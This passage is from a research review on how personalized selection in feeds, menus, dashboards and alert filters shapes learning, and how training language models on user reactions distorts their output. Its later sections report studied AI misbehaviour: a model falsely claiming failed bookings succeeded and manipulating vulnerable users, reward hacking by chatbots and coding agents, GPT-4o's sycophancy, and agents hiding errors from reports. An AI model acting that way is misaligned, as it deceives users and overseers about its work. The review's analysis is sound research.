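Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner (2025), in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, measured knowledge directly. They had 346 people learn eight invented categories, so nobody could bring in prior knowledge or political loyalties. Every item had six features that could help identify its category. Participants saw one item at a time over 128 trials, and each feature stayed hidden until the participant uncovered it.

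The personalization worked as follows.

1. **Record what the participant looks at.** For each of the six features, the software estimated how likely the participant was to uncover it, with the same formula as the maintenance agent's estimate of an expansion rate: (times uncovered + 1)/(trials + 2).
2. **Predict the response to each item.** From these estimates, the software predicted how many features the participant would uncover on each of 32 possible items. It had learned how to do this from other people's behaviour.
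3. **Select.** The 12 items with the highest predictions became candidates, and the software drew the next item from them at random, favouring those with higher predictions.
4. **Update and repeat.** The participant's choices on that item changed the estimates for the next trial.

The researchers adapted this from a published description of YouTube's recommender, replacing the chance of watching a video with the number of features uncovered. In one version, the software also revealed an item's features in the order the participant had tended to prefer.

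A control group saw all eight categories equally often and had to uncover every feature. Another group, the active learners, could skip features, but the algorithm did not select their items. Including this group makes it possible to separate the effect of being free to skip features from the effect of the algorithm's selection.

The algorithm reduced the variety of categories people saw, and they also tended to look at fewer features. In two of the three category arrangements, 109 of the 120 people under the algorithm never saw at least one category during the learning phase. In the final test, they confused the categories more than the control group did. Bahg and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 4 to 30, meaning the data fit a difference between the groups that many times better than no difference, which is moderate to strong evidence. The active learners showed no such distortion,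 so the freedom to skip features was apparently not enough to cause it.

People under the algorithm also tended to report high confidence even when they had learned almost nothing about an item and classified it wrongly. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, but it supports a part of premise 4 that attitude experiments rarely test, that readers don't notice the gaps in their knowledge. *How personalization guides (or distorts) learning* (Bahg, Galdo and colleagues, 2021) had reported similar distortion and overconfidence in simulated learners.

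The effect was not clear in every arrangement or on every measure. In the third arrangement, personalization made no clear difference, because some categories were so alike that even the control group mixed them up. The evidence was also weaker for accuracy (the share of correct answers), with Bayes factors as low as 1.4, than for the pattern of confusions. In a second test, participants judged whether two items belonged to the same category, and their answers showed no clear distortion.

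The task differs greatly from any real feed. The items had no meaning outside the experiment, and participants could not look anything up or ask a friend. They learned and took the test in a single experiment, whereas the user of a feed may return to a subject for years. The lack of other sources probably makes the harm larger than on a news site. But a real feed has far more than 32 items to choose from and can leave out a much larger share of them.

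Overconfidence may also depend on whether people know about the selection. Zhong and Deng, in *When Personalization Backfires*, showed 200 people the same reviews, described to some as an overall summary and to others as filtered to their preferences. Those who believed the reviews were filtered were less confident in their decisions, apparently because they wondered what was missing. Labeling content as filtered might therefore make readers more cautious, though they still would not know what had been left out.

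### Ranking rules and accurate beliefs

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, used material closer to what people see on a social network. A later version appeared at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in April 2026. About 500 Americans first voted on 72 short posts covering six topics. About 1,000 others then stated their beliefs on each topic, read a feed of three posts about it, and stated them again.

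Three topics were forecasts whose answers nobody yet knew, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. (It was.) The researchers could later check whether the posts had moved people towards the truth. They compared five ways of choosing the posts:

- **Random** selection.
- **Engagement**, which chose the posts with the most votes, whether up or down.
- **Personalized engagement**, which chose the posts with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.
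- **Bridging**, which chose the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
- **"Intelligence-based" ranking**, which chose posts that the other side had upvoted and the reader's own side had tended to pass over.

Participants rated the personalized engagement feed the most insightful and gave it the most upvotes, but Burton and colleagues report that it produced the least accurate beliefs. If that is right, a system that learned from participants' reactions would keep serving them the feed that informed them worst.

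The detailed results support a weaker claim. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 participants from each condition and checked which group's individual forecasts had improved more. Intelligence-based ranking did better than personalized engagement in 72% of comparisons and better than random posts in 80%, so these figures do not suggest that personalized feeds did worse than random ones. Intelligence-based ranking did better than engagement without personalization in only 25%. Engagement without personalization therefore did best on accuracy in these comparisons, and participants rated its posts as the least civil and most emotional.

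The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* quotes Burton as saying that intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy compared with engagement-based ranking. In the 2024 results, only the personalized version of intelligence-based ranking did so.

Comparing groups of 100 also makes small differences look large, because individual variation averages out. On a single topic, a 72% result for groups of that size corresponds to a gap of only about 0.06 SD between individuals, which could easily arise by chance with about 200 people per condition. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) adds that the effects varied greatly by topic and that the researchers deliberately simplified the algorithms. The experiment shows clearly that people's approval of a feed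 is a poor guide to its accuracy, but it doesn't establish which ranking informs them best.

Northwestern University (2026) describes a field experiment in which an engagement-based feed made users' perceptions of social norms about toxic political talk less accurate than a chronological feed did. Users are likely to infer other people's views from the feed itself, and the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before an election and nearly 80% after it.

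### Length of exposure, comparison and outcome

Some of the disagreement comes from how long the experiments lasted. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. Their own experiments averaged 23 minutes, which is longer than that median but still short compared with a daily habit. A slow effect, like slow narrowing, could go undetected in all of these studies. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán says that nobody knows whether the effect on X would grow or fade over time.

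Longer exposure does not always produce a larger effect. Seven weeks with X's algorithm changed people's views, but three months without Facebook's did not. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the ranking on three platforms for six months during the 2024 American election, in an experiment with 9,386 users. Their alternative rankings reduced affective polarization, which had not changed in the X or Facebook experiments. Because these rankings were new, the difference may come from what people saw rather than how long they saw it.

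The choice of comparison matters at least as much. Ludwig and colleagues compared matched articles with random ones, which produced a large difference in what people read. Liu and colleagues compared slanted and balanced systems that differed by one video in four. In the Facebook experiments, people in both groups had already used the algorithm, so any lasting effect of their earlier use would cancel out. Milli and colleagues point to another effect that such comparisons miss. If a ranking rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and users with a chronological feed will see those too.

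Effects also look larger when researchers measure something that changes easily. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after reading particular tweets, and found worse feelings towards political opponents. Guess and colleagues asked about general feelings weeks or months into their experiment, and found no change. On X, the algorithm changed opinions about current events but not party loyalty, so researchers who measured only party loyalty would have found no political effect.

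A null result on polarization provides little evidence about whether people missed facts. If a feed drops facts that favour both sides, attitudes may not shift in either direction. Many important facts, such as a product recall or a changed deadline, have no political side, so a polarization survey cannot detect that someone missed them.

Asking people what they have learned does not solve this, because they cannot report missing a fact they never saw. In the fourth experiment by Liu and colleagues, almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new, and growing extremity made no detectable difference to how much they reported learning.

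Two of the null results concern knowledge and count against a broad version of premise 4. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, and Nyhan and colleagues found none in belief in false claims. But voters also hear about a presidential election from television, newspapers and each other, so they can easily learn facts that are missing from one feed. Participants in the experiment with invented categories had no other source, and most of those under the algorithm never encountered part of what they were supposed to learn. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for facts that the reader can get only from the selection, although the only direct evidence for this is a single artificial task.

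## Menus, dashboards and alerts that hide what people do not use

Premise 5 holds that agent reports resemble feeds closely enough for findings about feeds to apply to them. Some older kinds of software resemble agent reports more closely than feeds do. Word processor menus, health dashboard panels and the alerts in a hospital's record system all help someone with a task, and each draws on a fixed set of parts, whereas a feed has an endless supply of new items. When such software hides the parts people do not use, researchers still have the full list, so they can check what users have stopped noticing.

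### What Word users wanted to hide

McGrenere (2002), in *The Design and Evaluation of Multiple Interfaces*, studied 53 users of Microsoft Word 97. An interviewer showed them pictures of the program's 265 menu and toolbar functions and asked whether they knew what each one did and whether they used it. On average, they used 27% of the functions and were familiar with 51%. A log of clicks would have captured only the first figure and missed the functions, about a quarter of the total, that people knew about but did not use.

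The participants also said how they would like Word to treat the functions they did not use.

| Statement | Agree | No opinion | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| I want only the functions I use | 24.5% | 9.4% | 66.0% |
| I prefer unused functions tucked away | 45.3% | 15.1% | 39.6% |
| It matters to me to keep discovering new functions | 50.9% | 18.9% | 30.2% |

Tucking functions away was much more popular than removing them, but fewer than half of the participants wanted it and almost 40% opposed it. The participants were not a random sample, so the exact percentages mean little.

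McGrenere then built a version of Word with two sets of menus, a small one containing functions the user had chosen and a complete one that was one click away. In a field study, 20 people compared it with Word's own adaptive menus, which chose what to show automatically. Participants felt better able to navigate and learn the program with the version they controlled. The maintenance agent's administrator has neither that control nor such easy access to the full set, because the agent chooses the headings and the missing ones are in a long log.

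### Faster with familiar commands, less aware of the rest

Designers usually judge a simplified menu by how quickly people work with it and how much they like it. In *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, Findlater and McGrenere (2007) proposed also measuring awareness, meaning how well people notice and can recall functions they have not used, have not heard about and have no strong reason to expect.

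They tested the idea on 30 people who had never used PowerPoint for more than viewing someone else's slides. Ten frequent users had earlier told the researchers which commands they used, and at least eight of the ten used 44 of the 260 commands in the main menus and toolbars. The newcomers worked in three groups of ten:

- The full group had all 260 commands.
- The minimal group saw only the 44 common ones.
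- The marked group could use only the 44, but most of the others stayed visible, with a faded icon and a small cross.

Everyone first used their own version for a simple task, which took about 15 minutes on average. They then used the full menus for a harder task, which took about 26 minutes and included 18 advanced commands that were new to them. Finally, they looked at a list of 20 real commands that neither task had used, mixed with five invented ones, and marked those they definitely remembered. Each person's score was the share of real commands they marked minus the share of invented ones, with negative scores counted as zero.

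| Average result | Full | Marked | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real commands "remembered" | 46% | 43% | 36% |
| Invented commands "remembered" | 10% | 12% | 24% |
| Corrected score, out of 20 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On speed alone, hiding 216 commands looked like a clear improvement. In the simple task, the minimal group found the PowerPoint commands significantly faster than the full group. Nobody in the minimal group reached the two-minute limit on a step, while people with the full menus reached it 1.6 times on average. The minimal group was also no slower at finding the same commands again in the full menus.

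On the recognition test, the minimal group scored less than half as well as the full group, even though its members had just spent 26 minutes with every command on display. They had spent about 15 minutes less with the full menus than the full group had, which may be the whole explanation. Even so, restoring the commands did not immediately make up for the time the commands had been missing.

More of the gap came from false memories than from forgotten commands. The ten people in the minimal group each saw five invented commands, and together they claimed to remember about 12 of the 50. The full group claimed to remember about five. These numbers are small and varied widely between people, but they fit the overconfidence that Bahg and colleagues found after personalized learning.

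All three groups took about the same time on the 18 advanced commands, roughly 13 minutes in total, so the experiment did not find that lower awareness slowed anyone down. Findlater and McGrenere suspect that the test was too weak to detect a difference, because finding advanced commands in the full menus was hard for everyone.

People's preferences did not indicate a problem either. Nine of the ten people in the minimal group preferred to keep the short menus over the full ones, and eight could imagine switching between the two for different tasks. In the marked group, nine of ten preferred the full menus. Greyed-out headings in a report might therefore keep readers partly aware of what is missing, but readers may dislike them.

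The researchers chose the commands for this study's short menus beforehand, based on other people's habits. The menus did not adapt to the people using them, so the experiment tests the effect of hiding commands but not the feedback loop.

### More accurate predictions, lower awareness

*Beyond performance* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2010) combined that experiment with two others on menus that rearrange themselves. These "split" menus put the commands the software expects the user to need next at the top and keep the rest below. In *Personalization*, a set of course slides on the paper, Cisternas gives the accuracy of the two versions Findlater and McGrenere compared as 50% and 78%.

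People worked faster with the more accurate version than with the less accurate one, but were less aware of the commands they had not used. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009) attributes this to attention, since people have little reason to look at the rest of the menu when the top nearly always contains the right command.

The other experiment tested whether this matters when the work changes. Thirty people each used both adaptive versions and an ordinary menu. They practised with one set of commands, and the researchers then timed them on commands they had not selected during practice. The ordinary menus had three extra items to match the length of the adaptive ones. Findlater and Gajos report that people did worse on the new tasks after using the highly accurate menus. The PowerPoint experiment had not detected this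 effect. Here, each person tried every version, so differences between people could no longer obscure it.

Awareness fell in the split menus even though every command stayed visible and users could still click it. Premise 3 (the system gets no evidence that could restore what it does not show) therefore did not apply. A report that listed all eight headings every morning, with the administrator's favourites at the top, might have a milder version of the same effect. Better predictions would not help, because greater accuracy lowered awareness in these experiments.

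A small screen increases both the benefit and the drawback of rearranging menus. Findlater and Gajos describe a comparison in which accurate split menus improved speed and satisfaction more on a screen the size of a handheld organizer than on a desktop screen, because navigating a small screen takes more effort. According to Cisternas, the small screen also lowered awareness. Findlater (2009), in *Supporting feature awareness and improving performance with personalized graphical user interfaces*, concludes that the benefits of rearranging menus are more likely to outweigh the drawbacks on small screens. A shorter morning report would similarly help people who read it on a phone the most, but they would probably also know the least about what it left out.

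Even the gain in speed depends on the design. In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere tested 27 people with menus that stayed fixed, menus that users arranged and menus that the software rearranged. Findlater and Gajos cite this work as evidence that frequent changes, sometimes after every selection, slow people down. An agent that reorders its report every morning could slow its readers down too.

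Menus differ from reports because someone who needs a hidden command, such as one for cropping a picture, knows what they want and can look for it. Dashboards and alerts are closer to reports because they contain news. If they hide a failed backup, an administrator may have no reason to look for it.

### A health dashboard that learns from the mouse

Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam (2026), in *Continuous Behavioral Synthesis for Adaptive Health Dashboards*, describe a working prototype that displays up to fourteen health measures, such as steps and sleep quality. A language model periodically redesigns the dashboard and writes an explanation of the changes for the user. Besides the user's profile and the time of day, it receives three kinds of feedback:

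- **Likes and dislikes**, from two small buttons on each panel.
- **Dragging.** If the user moves a panel towards the top, the system treats that measure as a priority.
- **Hover time.** If the pointer stays over a panel for long enough, the system counts this as attention.

The designers set the hover threshold at 500 milliseconds to filter out accidental mouse movements. That removes some noise, but it still misses users who read the day's step count without moving the mouse.

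Santilli and colleagues recognize that a user who attends to a panel for a long time may be confused, in which case the panel should be simpler, or interested, in which case it should offer more detail. In their scenarios, the system enlarges panels that receive sustained attention. If a chart puzzled the user, a larger and more detailed version may be the wrong response.

Dislikes have a stricter effect. Once the user dislikes a measure, the system excludes it from every later layout. The designers wanted to avoid annoying people by bringing back what they had rejected. But the dislike button sits on a panel with a particular kind of chart, and the system records the dislike against the measure. Someone who dislikes only the chart could therefore lose the measure as well. An excluded measure also cannot receive a like, a drag or a hover, so premise 3 is built into the rule.

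If a user dismissed the blood pressure display after months of normal readings, a dangerous reading would not bring it back, as with the backup status. But the user would at least have asked for the display to be removed.

Santilli and colleagues examined how the dashboard adapted in several scenarios but did not measure its effects on users. They state that the prototype is not evidence of better usability or health. The system also has no independent way to check whether a change has improved anything. The prototype does show that designers can already build this kind of selection for personal information.

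### Alerts that clinicians are likely to ignore

Hospital software warns clinicians about drug interactions, allergies, doses and overdue vaccinations. Clinicians override 49 to 96% of these alerts, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Many overrides are justified, but some have been linked to medication errors and serious harm, including deaths.

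Showing every alert is therefore not a safe default. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians overlook the true ones, which is part of what the medical literature calls alert fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reviews a study of British nurses that fits this account. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts in a shift reported greater losses of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10, though these self-reports cannot establish the cause.

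*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes software meant to reduce the burden of alerts at a large New York hospital system. The software handled a single alert, which reminded clinicians to offer a shingles vaccination. Over about two years, clinicians had responded to it in some way 16% of the time and ordered the vaccine 5% of the time. Individual response rates ranged from 0 to 92%, so the researchers trained a model to predict each response, mainly from the clinician's past responses, and retrained it every day. The software aimed to suppress the half of the alerts with the lowest predicted chance of a response.

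In a test on past data, clinicians had ignored all but 15 of the 6,490 alerts that the model ranked in the bottom half. The researchers then switched the system on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. It suppressed 44% of potential alerts.

| Weekly average | System off | System on |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 6,124 | 3,541 |
| Alerts with a response | 1,162 | 1,118 |
| Vaccine orders | 331 | 326 |

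The small falls in responses and orders were not statistically significant. Clinicians saw about 2,600 fewer alerts a week and ordered nearly as many vaccines, which helps people who have too many messages to read. But each condition ran for only three weeks, and orders varied so much from week to week that the data cannot rule out a drop of 10% or more in orders.

The design also kept the feedback loop from running for long. Every other week, clinicians saw all the alerts, which reminded them of the vaccine and gave the model new evidence. Alerts also continued for walk-in patients and for a patient's first primary care visit. A permanent system might do worse. Chen and colleagues warn that clinicians could adjust to seeing fewer alerts by ordering fewer vaccines.

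Nobody knows how many useful alerts the system removed. Chen and colleagues note that they could not measure how clinicians would have responded to the suppressed alerts. They judged usefulness by clicks and orders, and did not check whether each patient should have had the vaccine. A clinician who wrongly ignores the alert for an eligible patient leaves the same record as one who ignores it because the patient has already refused. The system could therefore send the fewest reminders to the clinicians who most neglect the vaccine, though they would probably have ignored the reminders anyway.

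Two reviews of medical records show that the harm from hiding alerts doctors override depends on the alert. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 289 cases in which doctors had overridden a warning about a drug and the patient's kidneys. Only 29.4% of the overrides were judged appropriate, so a filter trained on them would learn to hide many warnings that doctors should have followed. By contrast, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that only 7.3% of alerts were clinically appropriate. A filter trained on overrides would do much less damage there, although doctors' wrong responses were usually to appropriate alerts.

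Most research on such filters has not reached patients. For example, *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) used records of 6,453 prescriptions to predict how physicians would respond to alerts. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found ten studies that used AI to improve medication alerts in hospitals. Only two had put the alerts into practice, and none had tested its model on data from elsewhere.

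Other filters use a standard independent of clinicians' clicks. Chen and colleagues describe a 2015 competition to reduce false heart-rhythm alarms, in which the best programs removed 80% of the false alarms and missed 1% of the true ones. The organizers could count the missed alarms because they knew which alarms were real. Graafsma and colleagues describe an intensive care study by Bakker and colleagues in which the software showed only the drug-interaction alerts that were clinically relevant in that setting. The number of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12%.

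## Language models trained on their users' reactions

A recommender system, like a menu, dashboard or alert filter, selects from material that already exists. It can leave a video out of a feed or move it down the page, but it doesn't change the video. A language model writes what it shows, so if its training rewards favourable reactions, it can change the wording, the emphasis and even the work it does next.

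Findings about feeds may understate what learning from reactions can do to a report, because a language model has more options than a recommender. Suppose a backup stops after copying 180 of 212 gigabytes. A recommender could only show or hide the line "Backup failed at 180 GB". A language model could write "Backup 85% complete", which is accurate but sounds like good news, or mention the failure at the end of a cheerful summary. It could also skip backups on nights when they are likely to fail, so that it would have no failure to report. Someone who checked only which headings appeared would miss all of this.

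### Weights, memory and rules

Reactions can change an agent's behaviour in three ways:

- **Weights** are the numbers inside a model that determine its output. Training adjusts them so that well-received answers become more likely. Nobody can easily read off what the model has learned, and one update usually reaches every user.
- **Memory** is text that the software saves from earlier sessions and adds to the model's input later. The weights stay the same, and the notes normally affect only the user they came from.
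- **Prompts and rules** are standing instructions or thresholds that a person or a program revises in response to reactions. The maintenance agent's rule of listing the four most-opened parts is an example.

Most of the evidence concerns changes to model weights, with some on memory and very little on prompts and rules. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares changing weights, selecting among finished answers and revising a lasting prompt. All three can exploit mistakes in the scoring, but the same mistake can favour different behaviour under each. The comparison is based on formal analysis and a numerical illustration, not a trial with users.

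GitHub's programming assistant Copilot once used a rule of this kind. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an outside programmer found in 2022 that Copilot scored each possible code suggestion on 11 features, including whether the user had accepted the previous one. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. The score probably estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion, though this is a guess.

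### A booking agent that stopped mentioning errors

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

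In one setting, the user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error. During training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to cast doubt on the trip. The user was in much the same position as someone who reads an agent's report without the execution log. A real traveller would eventually discover the missing booking, but only after giving the rating.

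In another setting, users described problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Some gave good ratings when the model encouraged them, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background information, encouraging them and behaving appropriately with everyone else. The researchers first described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that description.

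Treating everyone alike would have earned lower ratings, because the two groups rewarded different replies. This kind of targeting is hard to catch. A random check of 100 conversations would include two vulnerable users on average, and about 13% of such checks would include none. On public tests for flattery and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training.

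Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by adding standard safety examples, but this did little, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The researchers consider this harder to detect.

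The researchers designed the simulated users' ratings to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such ratings but doesn't measure how common they are. A larger model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, also developed problematic behaviour. The booking result depends on the weakest assumption about users, because even careful users cannot accurately rate an error that is hidden from them.

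### Heart reactions to Meta's chatbot

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reactions from real users of Meta's chatbot, who could add a heart to a reply and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then used it to train a chatbot alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions live, each on at least a million prompts. The versions differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts.

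| Result | No weight | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The length of replies barely changed, so a word count would not have revealed the difference.

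A similar signal could teach a report-writing agent to make its work sound finished. An administrator would probably be more likely to thank the agent for a tidy closing paragraph than for questions or a list of unfinished work, which keep the job open. This is an inference from casual chat, where heart reactions are most natural. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

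Hearts still contained some useful information. New users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active the following week, though this is only a correlation. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it could not have kept a report accurate.

One possible remedy is to measure more than one reaction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes predicting several user behaviours over different periods. Designers can then reward some behaviours and penalize others, and can more easily spot a model that gains on one measure by losing on another.

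### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

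OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model update's sycophancy partly to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The update added these ratings as an extra reward signal, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

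OpenAI's first statement had emphasized the ratings more. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a post on its community forum, quotes the company as saying it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The release tests are at least as informative as the training. A small number of users had tried the model before launch, and their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the user data and launched. The user tests relied on the same kind of ratings as the training, so a model that had learned to win ratings by flattery would do well on them. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time and promised to add one.

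Replacing users with an AI judge does not necessarily stop a model from learning to agree with users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that training can increase agreement with users when the judge's instructions express supportiveness or courtesy through validation, deference or less correction. The paper limits this finding to such instructions.

### Learning to show nothing

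Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two models that it retrains on users' live reactions. One of them, Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit and displays a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with a key press. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Because wrong suggestions are distracting, Cursor wanted the model to learn when not to make one.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

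0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance and hiding the others. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated but works on the same principle. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so programmers would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

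With this reward, the maintenance agent would produce the same report as under the four-highest rule. Of the eight parts, only the summary, changes, tests and cost have opening rates above 25%. Listing the backup status would earn 0.07 − 0.25 = −0.18 on average, while omitting it would earn zero. A zero for showing nothing is reasonable in a code editor, because a missing suggestion only means that the programmer types a few more characters. But the agent would also get zero for leaving out a failed backup, which is a more serious omission.

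A trained model has an important advantage over a count of openings, because it can take account of what a line says and learn from many users at once. If other readers had opened nearly every line about a failed backup, the model could show such a line to an administrator who had never seen one. This weakens premise 3, that the system gets no evidence that could restore what it hides. But the choice of which reaction to train on then matters a great deal, because readers may be especially likely to open bad news yet give it poor ratings, as the simulated travellers did.

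Tab is the closest of these cases to adaptive reporting. None of the teams described here trained an agent on which parts of a report its readers expand, so applying the findings on code suggestions to reports is still an inference.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of a good suggestion. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It began to also measure how much of the accepted text stayed in the code. One of its newer models raised that amount by 20%.

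### Cursor's coding agent and the events it avoided

Cursor's Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the result before releasing it. In live comparisons, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, but the direction of the results is encouraging, and whether edits stay in the code is better evidence than a thumbs up.

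The same training produced two cases of reward hacking. In one, Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

In the other case, part of the reward depended on the agent's edits. The agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Asking is often appropriate when a request is ambiguous, which made the problem harder to spot. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the agent was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues say that editing would have dropped sharply without that change.

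In both cases, the agent avoided producing anything that could be penalized. Suppose a difficult task succeeds 30% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. The expected reward for trying is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so anything that guarantees a zero is better. The agent could get that zero by issuing a broken command, while Cursor was discarding such examples, or by asking a question instead of writing code. Tab also gets a zero when it makes no suggestion, but Cursor intended that.

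Leaving an error out of a report could also score a zero. If users react badly to errors they read about, and the designer records nothing for the others, a model can avoid losses by leaving errors out. The booking model did essentially this when it carried on as if the failed attempt had never happened.

Cursor argues that live training makes reward hacking riskier but also harder to get away with, because people who need to finish their work will notice and complain. That is plausible for broken commands and unwanted questions, which users can see. It is less reassuring for omissions, because readers rarely complain that a report left out something they don't know happened. Even the excess of questions was discovered through a separate count of edits. Someone designing reports would need a similar count, such as the share of logged errors that appear in the report.

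### Models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over a simulated audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of messages. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the winning messages, and in one version also on the audience's stated reasons for their choices.

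Another language model checked the messages for five kinds of problem, such as false product claims and disinformation. Across the two models tested, problems became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The changes in wording were sometimes small, as in two examples that a recommender could not have produced. In one, an untrained model advertised a watch case without mentioning its material. After training on winners, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after training on reasons as well, it mentioned silicone, which was not in the product description. In the other, a post about a bombing, "at least 78" deaths became 80.

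The percentages are relative changes. The largest increase, 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, was a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Llama was the exception. Its social media posts contained less disinformation after training, down from 7.78% to 5.53% when the training included the audience's reasons. For sales and elections, the paper's abstract pairs gains from some training runs with harms from others. For example, the method that sold most with Llama raised false claims by 5.7%, but the abstract lists its sales gain beside a 14.0% increase from another run.

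El and Zou also asked real people to choose between Llama's product pitches from before and after training. Participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so training with a simulated audience also made the pitches more appealing to people. The experiment did not measure whether buyers were worse off. Competition between sellers also differs from one agent reporting to its owner, though in both cases the audience must rely on the writer's account alone.

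### Mixed gains from chat logs

If users' reactions reliably identified good answers, a model trained on them should improve. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in users' messages to chatbots, such as "Great job!" or a request to label the axis of a chart. Feedback was common in long conversations, and most of it was negative.

Training on praise and complaints alone gave mixed results. The researchers then tested whether the content of complaints helped. A stronger model rewrote the unsatisfactory answers, either from scratch or using the user's complaint, and the researchers trained two smaller models on the results. The conversations came from two sources, which gave four comparisons. Including the complaint improved scores in three of the four on MT-Bench, a test with short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which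 has longer and more complex questions.

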